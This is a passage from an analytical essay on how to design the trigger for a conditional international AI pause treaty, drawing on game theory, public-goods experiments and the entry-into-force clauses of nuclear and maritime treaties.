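# Designing the activation condition of a conditional international AI pause

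## What an activation condition is, and what AI pause proposals say about one

In a conditional pause, states promise to halt or limit the development of the most capable AI systems, but each state's promise takes effect only once enough other states have made the same one. The activation condition, or trigger, defines "enough". It might require thirty states, the United States and China by name, or any group of states that together control a given share of the world's AI chips. States that have joined are participants, and the rest are outsiders. An early signer is a state that joins before the trigger is met, without knowing whether the pause will ever start.

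Activation conditions exist because a country that pauses alone seems to gain little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest country would take longer to catch up, perhaps a couple of years. The group works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They therefore have no motive to understate the value of a pause.

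### What a pause would limit

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, when computer chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the best anyone has built. Engineers measure a run's size in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it uses. The Nvidia H100 chip, a common yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so one H100 would take about 32 years to complete 10^24 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s running perfectly would take less than three hours.

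This kind of processing capacity is called compute, and most proposals limit it. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found thresholds for regulating a training run that ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Proposals limit compute partly because larger runs have tended to yield more capable models, and partly because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so authorities can find, count and withhold them, unlike ideas. The review also notes the objection that the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. The alternatives, which are the quality of the training data or a forecast of what the model will be able to do, are harder to measure.

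Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The cap is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took roughly four times that much compute to train. People could keep using existing models, on chips in monitored buildings. The proposal would also restrict research, because better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold each year.

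### An assurance contract and its treaty form

Economists use the term "assurance contract" for a promise that binds only if others make it too. Suppose ten firms on a river want a flood wall that costs 100, and each would gain 30 from having it. A firm that pays its share of 10 when the others don't loses the money and gets no wall, so each firm waits and the wall isn't built. Now suppose each firm can sign a contract that obliges it to pay only if all ten sign. A firm that signs pays nothing if another refuses, and is 20 better off if all ten sign.

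If the contract requires eight signatures and each signer pays 12.5, the wall can be built even if two firms refuse. But those two firms each gain 30 without paying, while each signer gains only 17.5, so every firm would prefer to be one of the two. If the contract requires all ten signatures, no firm can free ride, but any one of them can block the project or demand payment for signing. An activation condition for states involves the same trade-off between tolerating refusals and preventing free riding.

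A pause is also harder to arrange than a wall. The firms pay once, whereas states would have to keep complying for years while rivals watch. A firm that stays out of the contract benefits from the wall without paying, but a state that stays out of a pause can continue training and overtake those that stopped. It therefore matters which states stay out, and a count of members does not show that.

Treaties have long worked as assurance contracts. A government first signs the text, which ordinarily signals support without binding the state to the treaty's main duties. The state later ratifies the treaty, or formally consents to it, usually after approval at home (in the United States, by two thirds of the Senate). It then lodges its instrument of ratification with a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. The treaty's duties begin when it enters into force, which for many treaties happens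 once the depositary holds a set number of instruments.

The general rule is in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work. A treaty enters into force in whatever manner and on whatever date its text provides or the negotiating states agree. Where they have settled nothing, it waits until every negotiating state has consented. A state that consents after the start takes on the duties from the date of its consent, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The same article gives the clauses on entry into force legal effect from the adoption of the text; otherwise a trigger could not operate before the treaty that contains it. Article 18 adds a thin interim duty, under which a state that has signed must not act to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. (The United States never ratified the Convention, though it accepts many of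 its rules as customary law. China joined in 1997.)

A pause can begin later than the treaty that establishes it. The treaty could enter into force early, with a handful of members, and set up an agency to count chips, while the ban on large training runs waited for its own trigger. This is worth considering if the trigger depends on a measured share of world compute, because an inspectorate created only when the pause begins could not do the measuring beforehand.

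### Starting, justifying and ending a pause

An activation condition concerns who has joined. Proposals also contain conditions about danger, described in similar terms. Scholefield and colleagues recommend what they call a conditional AI safety treaty, but their condition is a level of risk. Developers above a compute threshold would submit to audits, and a network of government AI safety institutes could halt any project whose risks it judged unacceptable. Such a treaty still needs a rule for when it takes effect, because a government might accept that the danger justifies a pause but refuse to begin until its rivals do.

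The conditions for ending a pause are separate from the condition that activates it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the cap, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. Scher and colleagues would want, among other things, a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years of demonstrated success before anyone lifted the limits. Finke examined arms and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none with criteria for voiding the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

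The conditions for starting and ending a pause overlap in one respect. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state may in narrow circumstances withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke finds it hard to foresee which changes would qualify under an AI agreement, but suggests that one likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. A trigger is supposed to establish that no such outsider exists, but only on the day the trigger is met.

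### What the drafts provide about their own start

Among the main drafts, only the model treaty in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has an explicit entry-into-force clause. The treaty would ban civilian and military systems above 10^24 FLOP and enter into force 60 days after the second state ratified. If Malta and Iceland ratified, it would be in force but would constrain nobody who trains frontier models. If the United States and Malta ratified, the United States would have to stop while China carried on. The United States could withdraw, but only six months after giving notice, which is about as long as the lead that Scher and colleagues estimate it has. A threshold of two would rarely keep a treaty from taking effect, but it gives no protection to an early signer with a large AI industry.

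MIRI's proposal exists in two versions. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. None of its fifteen articles fixes when the treaty starts, though several depend on that date. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and hand over a register of them. A review conference follows after three years. The compute cap also depends on the start date, because the draft treats further training of any model that predates the treaty as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

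Without an entry clause, the treaty would fall under the Article 24 default unless the negotiators agreed on something else, so every negotiating state would have to consent. This is the most demanding trigger possible for a treaty meant to cover the whole world, since any one negotiating government could hold it up indefinitely. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they describe the text as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law.

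The longer version, by Scher and colleagues, has no article on entry into force either, but in effect it requires both the United States and China to join. They are the first two members of its Executive Council, each with a veto, and inspectors from both must approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP, so the agreement could not function without them. Scher and colleagues expect that nearly all other states would follow once both joined. They also note that Taiwan would complicate a written requirement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its diplomatic status is contested. They suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. A trigger that counted only instruments of ratification would not include such a declaration.

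Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route, from joint declarations through information exchange to negotiated limits, with the formal agreement in the fourth of six stages. They do not specify how many states, or which ones, must complete a stage before the next begins.

Finke assumes that the NATO members and China have signed and that some states with much weaker but still appreciable AI capability have not. This is deliberately pessimistic, because Finke thinks every state able to host frontier development would likely sign. But the assumed signatories do not include Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, which are central to making advanced chips, so anyone designing an activation condition would have to decide whether a pause could safely begin without them.

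One early proposal has no activation condition. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil urged the United States and Britain to adopt national compute caps immediately, and the first country to do so would then draft the international treaty. That country would have to limit its own compute before others did, which is the exposure a conditional pause is meant to remove.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

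Governments are not discussing any treaty text of this kind, and American officials have argued against making concessions. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had to win the AI race and that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. But a week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Washington was open to discussing shared AI risks with China at talks that weekend.

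The talks have produced a channel for warnings. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a November report in The Straits Times, says Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an AI alert system when they met at the White House in September. But in early October, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described it as something the United States was going to propose, so the September understanding may have been an agreement in principle. On 10 November, Bessent set out plans for a wider dialogue on superintelligence, which Trump and Xi were to advance the following week in Shenzhen, at their third meeting of the year. The Straits Times report says the dialogue covers shared testing methods and a direct line for serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it includes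 no commitment to slow AI development.

This is roughly the second stage in Scher and colleagues' sequence, when the two governments open secure channels between officials. Limits on training come in the third stage.

An activation condition can address only one of the two kinds of American objection. Bessent fears that China will pull ahead, and a condition that requires China's participation addresses that fear directly, provided inspectors can verify that China has really stopped. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which no activation condition can guarantee. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead under their proposed agreement, and a government that values the lead for its own sake may refuse a pause even if every rival has joined.

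### The designer's tasks

The drafter of the missing activation condition must first work out what would make it safe for a state to commit early, and then choose what to count. A head count requires only a certain number of states, whichever they are. A named-state condition lists the states that must join. A share condition requires participants to hold a given percentage of a measured total, such as world AI compute or chip production. A combined condition uses several of these tests.

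Using national shares of AI compute in the condition creates a measurement problem, because no official register of the world's AI chips exists. Shares also shift every quarter, so the drafters may prefer a frozen baseline, a table of shares fixed on one day and used whatever happens later. They must also appoint a certifier whose finding that the condition is met has legal effect. The share to require depends on outside compute, the capacity that non-members would still control, and on what they could train with it under a given cap.

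The designer then has to look for ways a state or company could satisfy the clause on paper or block it for advantage, and decide whether pledges by AI companies should count towards it. The condition also has to allow for delay, since a signature given in one year may become binding in a later one, when chips and algorithms have advanced. Finally, the designer has to test the finished condition against plausible coalitions to see which would trigger it.

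## What the condition must achieve for a state that signs early

Before signing, a government needs to know how much of the world a pause must cover for it to be better off inside the pause than with no pause at all. A short inequality captures the comparison. Let s be the share of the world's frontier AI capacity that the pause covers, from 0 to 1. State i gains B(s), mainly because fewer dangerous systems get built, and this gain grows with s. It pays a cost c, which is the value of the products, research and military uses it gives up. It also risks a loss L if an outsider overtakes it while it stands still. The probability of that loss, q, rises with 1 − s, the share left outside. The pause is safe for state i when

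B(s) ≥ c + L·q(1 − s)

Every term is measured relative to a world without a pause, so q is only the extra risk from stopping. As s grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so if the inequality holds at one share, it holds at every larger one. The smallest share at which it holds is the state's safe share.

Some states may have no safe share. When nothing remains outside the pause, q is zero and the inequality holds only if B(1) covers c, which it could fail to do for a government that values its lead for its own sake. The inequality also treats L·q as an average, which suits an insurer better than a defence ministry. A government that regards falling behind as intolerable will in effect set L very high, and its safe share will approach 100%.

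### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has estimated these quantities for a real state, and the figures here are invented to show how the inequality works. The example state holds 15% of frontier capacity. Its gain is 100 times s, its cost is 20, its loss if a rival overtakes it is 200, and q is half the share left outside.

| Share covered by the pause | Gain | Cost | Expected loss | Net result |
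|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (the state alone) | 15 | 20 | 85 | −90 |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 60 | −40 |
| 60% | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 20 | +40 |
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 0 | +80 |

This state's safe share is 60%. Suppose it signs an unconditional pause and stops at once, hoping that others follow. If nobody does, it loses 90. If enough states follow to raise coverage to 80%, it gains 40. Signing makes sense only if it puts the chance of reaching 80% coverage above about 69%, and few governments are that confident in their rivals.

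Suppose the state signs the same pause with a condition set at 80%. If the others don't join, the state never has to pause and loses nothing. If they do, it gains 40. Signing therefore can't leave it worse off, however pessimistic its government is. A condition set at 40% wouldn't protect it this way, because the pause could begin at a point where the state loses 40.

The safe share varies by state. If L were 400 and everything else stayed the same, it would be about 73%. For a state with almost no AI industry, with a cost of 5 and a possible loss of 20, it would be about 14%. Such a state can safely accept almost any trigger, so its signature is poor evidence that a trigger is high enough. The condition has to be at least as high as the highest safe share among the states the pause needs.

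### Schelling's smallest viable coalition

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied yes-or-no choices whose results depend on how many other people choose the same way. Most hockey players at the time went without helmets because the others did, although many thought this foolish. One player remarked that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear them.

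Schelling supposes n identical players. Each does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, yet each is better off the more the others cooperate. He defines k as the size of the smallest group whose members do better by all cooperating, while everyone else refuses, than they would if nobody cooperated. If k equals n, a contract is worth signing only if it includes everybody.

The safe share is k expressed as a proportion, with the danger from outsiders added. Schelling's version assumes that only the number of cooperators matters, not who they are, which is false for AI. He partly fixes this by letting a player who affects others twice as strongly, and is twice as sensitive to them, count as two. That is the reasoning behind weighting states by compute, but it works only where a state's effect on others and its sensitivity to them grow together. They don't for a state that makes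 many of the world's chips but trains few frontier models.

Whether k itself is the right thing to count depends on the problem. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to cover its cost, however many others enjoy the light. Saving the whales depends instead on how many whalers keep hunting without limit, and if enough do, no group of whalers gains by holding back. In Schelling's example of a crowded port, the port clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once, and owners who join the scheme operate a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 participants are just enough, because they keep 30 vessels moving and the ten outsiders bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all would have to take part. A pause resembles the whaling and the port more than the lighthouse, so a threshold that was high enough when diplomats wrote it can become too low as new states acquire the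 ability to train frontier models.

Schelling also describes situations in which cooperation becomes each player's best choice once enough others cooperate. Someone may want to carry a gun if everybody else does, but prefer not to if nobody does, and Schelling wonders whether nations and nuclear weapons are like that. Such situations have two stable outcomes, and people can stay stuck in the worse one because nobody will move first. If governments race on AI mainly because they fear each other, an activation condition might only need to bring in enough of them that the rest would join willingly. If they race for the benefits of winning, members will want to leave however many others have joined, and inspection and penalties must keep the pause in place once it begins.

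### Why a threshold can hold a larger group together

Environmental economists have studied the same problem for treaties, which no higher authority can enforce. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) built two models, one in which an agreement's membership and terms are determined together and one in which countries interact repeatedly. In both models, when many countries share the resource, agreements achieve little more than countries would without cooperating.

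*The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) shows with an example why members leave a large coalition. Ten players start with 8 each. Contributing costs a player 7 and gives 3 to everyone, including the contributor. If six contribute, each ends with 8 + 18 − 7 = 19. If one of the six leaves and the other five carry on, the leaver ends with 8 + 15 = 23. Members therefore keep leaving until three remain. If one of those three left, the remaining two would lose by contributing, so they would stop too and everyone would be back at 8. The stable coalition therefore has three members, and the other seven players benefit without contributing.

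If a clause is added that voids the agreement unless six players join, a member who leaves a group of six ends up with 8 instead of 23, so all six stay. A seventh player still does better outside (26 against 22), so participation stops at six. For a pause, this means the threshold may set the maximum participation as well as the minimum, so a designer shouldn't set it low in the hope that later members will supply the missing coverage. Scher and colleagues do expect nearly everyone to follow the United States and China into their agreement, but this would take pressure from those two or a tipping point of the kind Schelling described.

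*Creating a good atmosphere* (Black, Levi and de Meza, 1993), a paper on the greenhouse effect, found that the best level for a minimum-ratification clause changes fairly little with circumstances, and that having a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects. Barrett is more pessimistic about large numbers, and the clause explains the difference. There may also be a statistical reason: with many countries, the proportion willing to ratify is easier to predict, so a negotiator can set the level just below it. This advantage doesn't carry over to frontier AI, where a refusal by one of two or three states would upset any forecast.

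In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) let countries choose the threshold by unanimous vote before any of them decides whether to join. They prove that a partial coalition forms and that the threshold sustains it. This explains why countries that don't intend to sign a treaty often agree to its participation rule, a question Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) raised in an earlier version. But the countries in their model are identical, and any of them might end up benefiting from the treaty without joining. The United States and China know in advance that a pause cannot start without them, so they have no such reason to vote for a clause that lets others free-ride.

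*Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag 2009; journal version 2015) models unequal countries. Any country may join, and the countries again choose the threshold. According to *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule* (Li, Fujita and Zhang 2024), that threshold is the sum of the emission cuts that members would have made without a treaty, and members can compensate one another. A country therefore counts for more if it would have cut more on its own, which makes this the closest measure in the theory to a compute share. A pause could not use the measure directly, because few governments would cut frontier training without a treaty and the sum would be close to zero. The designer would have to weight states by what they could build instead.

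### Why "nobody signs" remains possible

A well-placed condition removes the danger of signing early but doesn't give states a reason to do so. A government that expects no other state to sign gains nothing by signing, because its signature alone can't start the pause. If every government expects this, nobody signs, and none of them can improve matters by changing only its own decision. Game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium.

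*Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) proves that the equilibrium in which no one joins survives under every participation rule it considers. The paper treats this equilibrium as weak because each player is indifferent between joining and refusing. If we count only equilibria in which every player would lose by switching, and the rule has a single fixed threshold, the only remaining outcome is an agreement with exactly the required number of members.

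Signing has small drawbacks for a government even if the pause never activates, because ratification takes legislative time and antagonizes companies at home. Suppose, with the invented numbers again, that signing means a loss of 2 and that the state's signature is needed for a pause worth 40 to it. The state should then sign if it sees more than a 5% chance that the others will do their part, compared with about 69% for an unconditional pause. But if the treaty made signatories start registering and relocating their chips at once, and this raised that loss to 20, the threshold would rise to 50%. Duties that apply before activation should therefore be light, but a share condition makes this difficult because it requires early measurement.

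### What happened in the laboratory

Gerber and colleagues tested their theory on 196 students in groups of four, who played ten rounds for money. Each student had 20 tokens a round, and every token put into a common pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Students could first join an agreement that obliged its members to put in all their tokens. If nobody contributed, each kept 20. If all four joined, each got 32. If three joined and the fourth put in nothing, the members got 24 each and the outsider got 44.

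Agreements formed in 57% of cases when all four students had to join, 44% when three sufficed, and 53% when groups tried for unanimity first and then fell back on three. These differences were not statistically significant, but average contributions were clearly lower under the three-member rule (9.3 tokens) than under unanimity (13.6). Students were more willing to join when nobody could profit by staying out. The three-member rule also worked less well as a fallback than when it was offered from the start, perhaps, as Gerber and colleagues suggest, because the failed first attempt showed that somebody intended to free ride.

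*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) reports an experiment in which 72 people, in groups of six, voted in each of 20 rounds on how many members an agreement needed to take effect. They then decided one at a time whether to join, with the running tally on their screens. When everyone's contribution was useful, agreements formed in 85% of trials. Groups usually voted for a threshold of six, and 95% of those agreements formed. In other sessions, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so three was the efficient group size, and agreements formed in only 47.5% of trials. Groups adopted a threshold of three 59 times, and 31 of those agreements failed, nearly always because a player whose signature was needed refused to join. Eighteen of the players who blocked an agreement in this way had voted for the threshold of three.

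In the version with equal payoffs, a player who blocked an agreement of three gave up 3.5 to prevent each free rider from gaining 13.5. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal results, and their model shows how such a player could vote for three members and then refuse to be one of them. McEvoy found in *Not It* that when thresholds leave room for free riders, people hurry to opt out, and they hurry more when free riding pays better. A state could do the same by announcing early that it will never join, leaving others to fill the quota.

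The 2008 experiment by McEvoy and colleagues used groups of ten and the payoffs described earlier. A threshold of three succeeded in 96% of trials. With a threshold of six and a higher cost of contributing, success fell to 62%. The experimenters then let members cheat, but inspected each member with a probability of 80% and imposed a fine large enough, on average, to make cheating unprofitable. With a threshold of six, agreements formed in 54% of trials, and 32% of members cheated anyway. Members who complied earned 7.67 on average, slightly less than the 8 they would have had with no agreement. With a threshold of ten, agreements formed in 88% of trials. Nearly as many members cheated, but those who complied earned 15.46.

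The players in these experiments had a few dollars at stake and a minute to decide, which is far from the conditions of a treaty negotiation. Gerber and colleagues think their basic findings will probably hold in more complex settings, but there are two reasons for caution in applying them to a pause. First, every player gained from full participation and could see this in a table, so the games did not test a unanimity rule with a player who preferred failure, as a government might. Second, outsiders did members no harm beyond earning more than they did. An outsider to a pause could overtake its members, so governments have a stronger motive than envy to refuse a threshold that leaves a rival out. The finding most likely to carry over is that a threshold set at the bare minimum leaves no margin for cheating.

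### Protection against likelihood

A higher threshold protects more signers, but fewer coalitions can meet it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each required state has an independent 80% chance of joining. Two states would both join 64% of the time, five would all join 33% of the time, and ten only 11%. Real decisions are not independent, because Beijing's answer depends on Washington's. The experiments also show that a demanding rule can itself make people more willing to join, but this helps only with players who would like the agreement to exist.

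The threshold therefore can't exceed the combined share of capacity held by states that would join on some terms, and it must not fall below the highest safe share among the states the pause needs. If the needed states have safe shares of 60% and 73%, and states that refuse on any terms hold 25% of capacity, a threshold of 74% would work. If the refusers hold 30%, any threshold high enough to protect the state with the 73% safe share could never be met.

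The designer then has to change the terms of the pause. Payments would lower c for a reluctant state, and controls on chip exports might lower q by limiting what outsiders can build. Li and colleagues analyse a scheme that takes effect once enough countries promise to pay others to join. Under certain conditions, exactly the required number of countries make that promise and all the others join. The scheme depends on the payers keeping their promise, and money would do little to persuade a state whose main fear is L.

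Negotiators bring their countries' interests to the choice of threshold. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (Kesternich 2016) reports a survey of delegates to the climate talks. Those from small countries with little bargaining power favored large membership requirements, while those from industrialized countries wanted a small club of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition preferred emission thresholds low enough for a treaty to start without them. States may likewise propose thresholds for an AI pause based more on whether they hope to stay out than on what would be safe.

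### Three tests for a proposed condition

The inequality yields three tests, which the following sections apply to each type of condition.

A state that signs early relies on s, so someone must be able to measure s before the pause begins, accurately enough that an error would not change whether the state gains or loses. In the invented example, a reported 62% is just above the safe share, but if the true figure were 52%, the state would lose 16.

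The condition must be hard to manipulate. Activation would stop rivals' training runs, so some states will have a reason to make the condition look satisfied when it isn't. Others will want to keep it just short of being met, or to demand concessions in exchange for the last signature it needs.

The threshold must be at least as high as the safe share of every state that the pause needs, with a margin for cheating. If the pause activated at 70% coverage and states with 30% of the participants' capacity kept training in secret, real coverage would be 49%, and the state in the example would lose 22.

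Likelihood of activation is used only to choose among conditions that pass all three tests. If it were applied first, it would favor Miotti's trigger of two ratifications, which is easy to measure but far too low.

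## Counting states or naming the states that must join

Conditions that count states or name them are the easiest triggers to measure. The depositary counts the instruments of ratification or checks them against a list, and nobody has to estimate how many chips a country owns. Whether these conditions also make restraint safe for early signers depends on which states join. Four treaties give some evidence.

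| Treaty | Condition | Opened for signature | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Three depositary governments and 40 other states | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | All 44 states listed in Annex 2 | 24 September 1996 | Not in force |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 states | 20 September 2017 | 22 January 2021 |
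| High Seas Treaty | 60 states | 20 September 2023 | 17 January 2026 |

### Head counts

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, test, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Under Article 15, it took effect 90 days after the fiftieth ratification, by Honduras in October 2020. More than 70 states have now joined, but none of the nine with nuclear weapons has, and none of those nine took part in the negotiations.

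The treaty's supporters accepted this because they wanted to stigmatize the weapons, and for that a treaty in force mattered more than Russia's signature. Their own safety did not depend on the trigger either. A state with no arsenal and no plans for one gives up almost nothing by joining, so its safe share is close to zero.

An AI pause that needed fifty states could fail in the same way as Miotti's trigger of two, because states that train no large models would probably sign first. Raising the number further does not solve this, because any count below the United Nations' full membership of 193 can be met without the United States. Even a count of 192 would guarantee only that at least one of the United States and China had joined.

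The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters outside national jurisdiction, needed 60 ratifications and got them in two years. Neither the United States nor China was among the first 60. Under Article 68, the European Union's own ratification does not count in addition to those of its member states, a rule worth copying. The EU's 27 members can still supply 27 of the 60 ratifications, while the United States can supply only one.

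A head count suits the High Seas Treaty because sixty states can usefully set up its institutions, start work on protected areas and assess the effects of their own activities without the rest. A head count could likewise start the first stage of an AI treaty, in which an agency counts chips before any ban applies.

### The short list in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under Article IX, the NPT would enter into force once its three depositary governments (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) and forty other signatories had ratified it. That took twenty months. Washington and Moscow both deposited their ratifications on 5 March 1970, and the treaty entered into force that day, so neither superpower had to commit first and wait for the other.

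The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect under unusually favorable conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union had largely written the text, both wanted other countries to stay non-nuclear, and neither had to give up a weapon. The list of states that had to ratify also left out the difficult cases. France and China already had nuclear weapons but joined only in 1992. West Germany and Japan, which could have built them, signed shortly before the treaty took effect, and West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

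The NPT could tolerate these gaps because West Germany and Japan were under American protection, and a new nuclear power would not have made the existing arsenals useless. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons outside it or after leaving. They consider one superintelligence built by a non-member comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so they would not accept four such exceptions. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller could accept more gaps, but would still have to explain what protects members if an outsider overtakes them.

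The NPT is a good model for an AI pause because it could take effect only after a few named states and a set number of others had ratified it. Naming states ensures that the pause does not begin without those whose absence would be dangerous, and requiring a number of others makes the agreement more than a private bargain between the named states.

### The long list in the test-ban treaty

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, it enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) counts 178 ratifications as of March 2026. The CTBTO, the organization preparing to run the treaty, reports in *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* that Tonga has since ratified. But only 35 of the 44 Annex 2 states have ratified.

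*A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), an account of the talks by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, explains how the negotiators chose such a demanding condition. Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that every state able to test a nuclear weapon join before the ban took full effect. At the time, those states were the five declared nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Any of the eight that stayed outside could have gone on testing while the others stopped, and the same fear motivates a conditional AI pause.

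The negotiators found it impossible to name only the eight. Britain suggested requiring accession by the states with no treaty obligation to forgo nuclear weapons, which covered only those eight, but India, China and Israel objected that this singled them out. The negotiators then looked for another criterion that would give a longer list containing all eight. In May 1996 Britain proposed the 37 states hosting important monitoring stations, and India responded by withdrawing its stations. The chairman, Jaap Ramaker, finally chose states that both belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the forum holding the talks, and appeared in published tables of countries with nuclear reactors, from which India could not easily remove itself.

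Several countries had proposed softer conditions:

- India and Australia were among those who favored a simple number, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 states.
- The United States favored any forty states plus the five declared nuclear powers.
- Iran suggested 65 out of a list of 68, but delegates pointed out that the missing three could all be nuclear-armed.
- Ramaker proposed keeping a strict list for five years and then letting 75 ratifying states start the treaty, with a two-thirds vote if any of them asked for one. Russia and Britain rejected this.

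Only a conference of ratifying states survived, and it had no power to waive the list. Some delegates called it a "handwringing conference". It met again in September 2025 and urged the nine missing states to ratify.

The nine are the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which signed but never ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed; and Russia, which ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Egypt, Iran and North Korea are on the list only because of the reactor criterion, but a list of just the eight states the negotiators cared about would be stuck too, because only Britain and France among them have ratifications in place. The American formula would also be stuck. A requirement for any 65 ratifications would have been met long ago, but the treaty would not have bound the United States or China.

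Long lists are also fragile because each added state is another that might refuse. If each state had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, all the states on a list of 44 would ratify only 41% of the time, compared with 94% for a list of three.

### What Russia's withdrawal changed

President Putin signed the law revoking Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 2 November 2023. *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kuramitsu, 2023) links the decision to worsening tensions with the United States over the war in Ukraine. The speaker of the Duma, Russia's lower house, complained that the United States had gone 23 years without ratifying the treaty. Russia's envoy in Vienna said the law put the two countries on an equal footing, according to *CTBT deratification puts Russia on par with US* (TASS, 2023).

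Russia's revocation changed little in law. The number of required states that had ratified fell from 36 to 35. Russia is still a signatory, and the disarmament campaign ICAN pointed out in *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty* that it must still not defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

The speed of the withdrawal matters more to a designer. The CTBT requires a departing member to give six months' notice and state its reasons, but that rule does not apply until the treaty is in force. The depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Russian Federation* (2023), shows that Russia's withdrawal took effect on 3 November, one day after the date on the foreign minister's letter.

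States can therefore withdraw their ratifications while the treaty waits for others to join, and a government that ratified first can cite its rival's delay as a reason to leave. An AI treaty could include a provision, in force before the pause starts, that requires notice for withdrawing a ratification. Better still, the United States and China could deposit their ratifications on the same day, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1970.

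### What waiting has cost the test ban

The CTBT's monitoring network is already running, with 307 certified facilities, but inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. This mattered in February 2026, when the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The network's stations can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but that day they recorded two far smaller seismic events, twelve seconds apart. Robert Floyd, who heads the preparatory organization, said these data alone were not enough to determine the cause, and the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. An inspection soon after the event might have settled the question. The drafters of an AI pause should therefore let inspections begin before the pause does, under a condition that is easier to meet.

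The treaty has still had some effect. North Korea is the only country to have declared a nuclear test since 1998, and most nuclear powers maintain voluntary moratoria on testing. But this restraint is weakening. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again, and Lederer reported a UN warning that any new test could set off another arms race (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

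An AI pause agreement that never entered into force would probably produce less restraint than the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has. The United States and Russia had each conducted hundreds of nuclear tests before they stopped, so they gave up little by stopping. AI companies would have to give up their next product.

### Which states an AI condition should name

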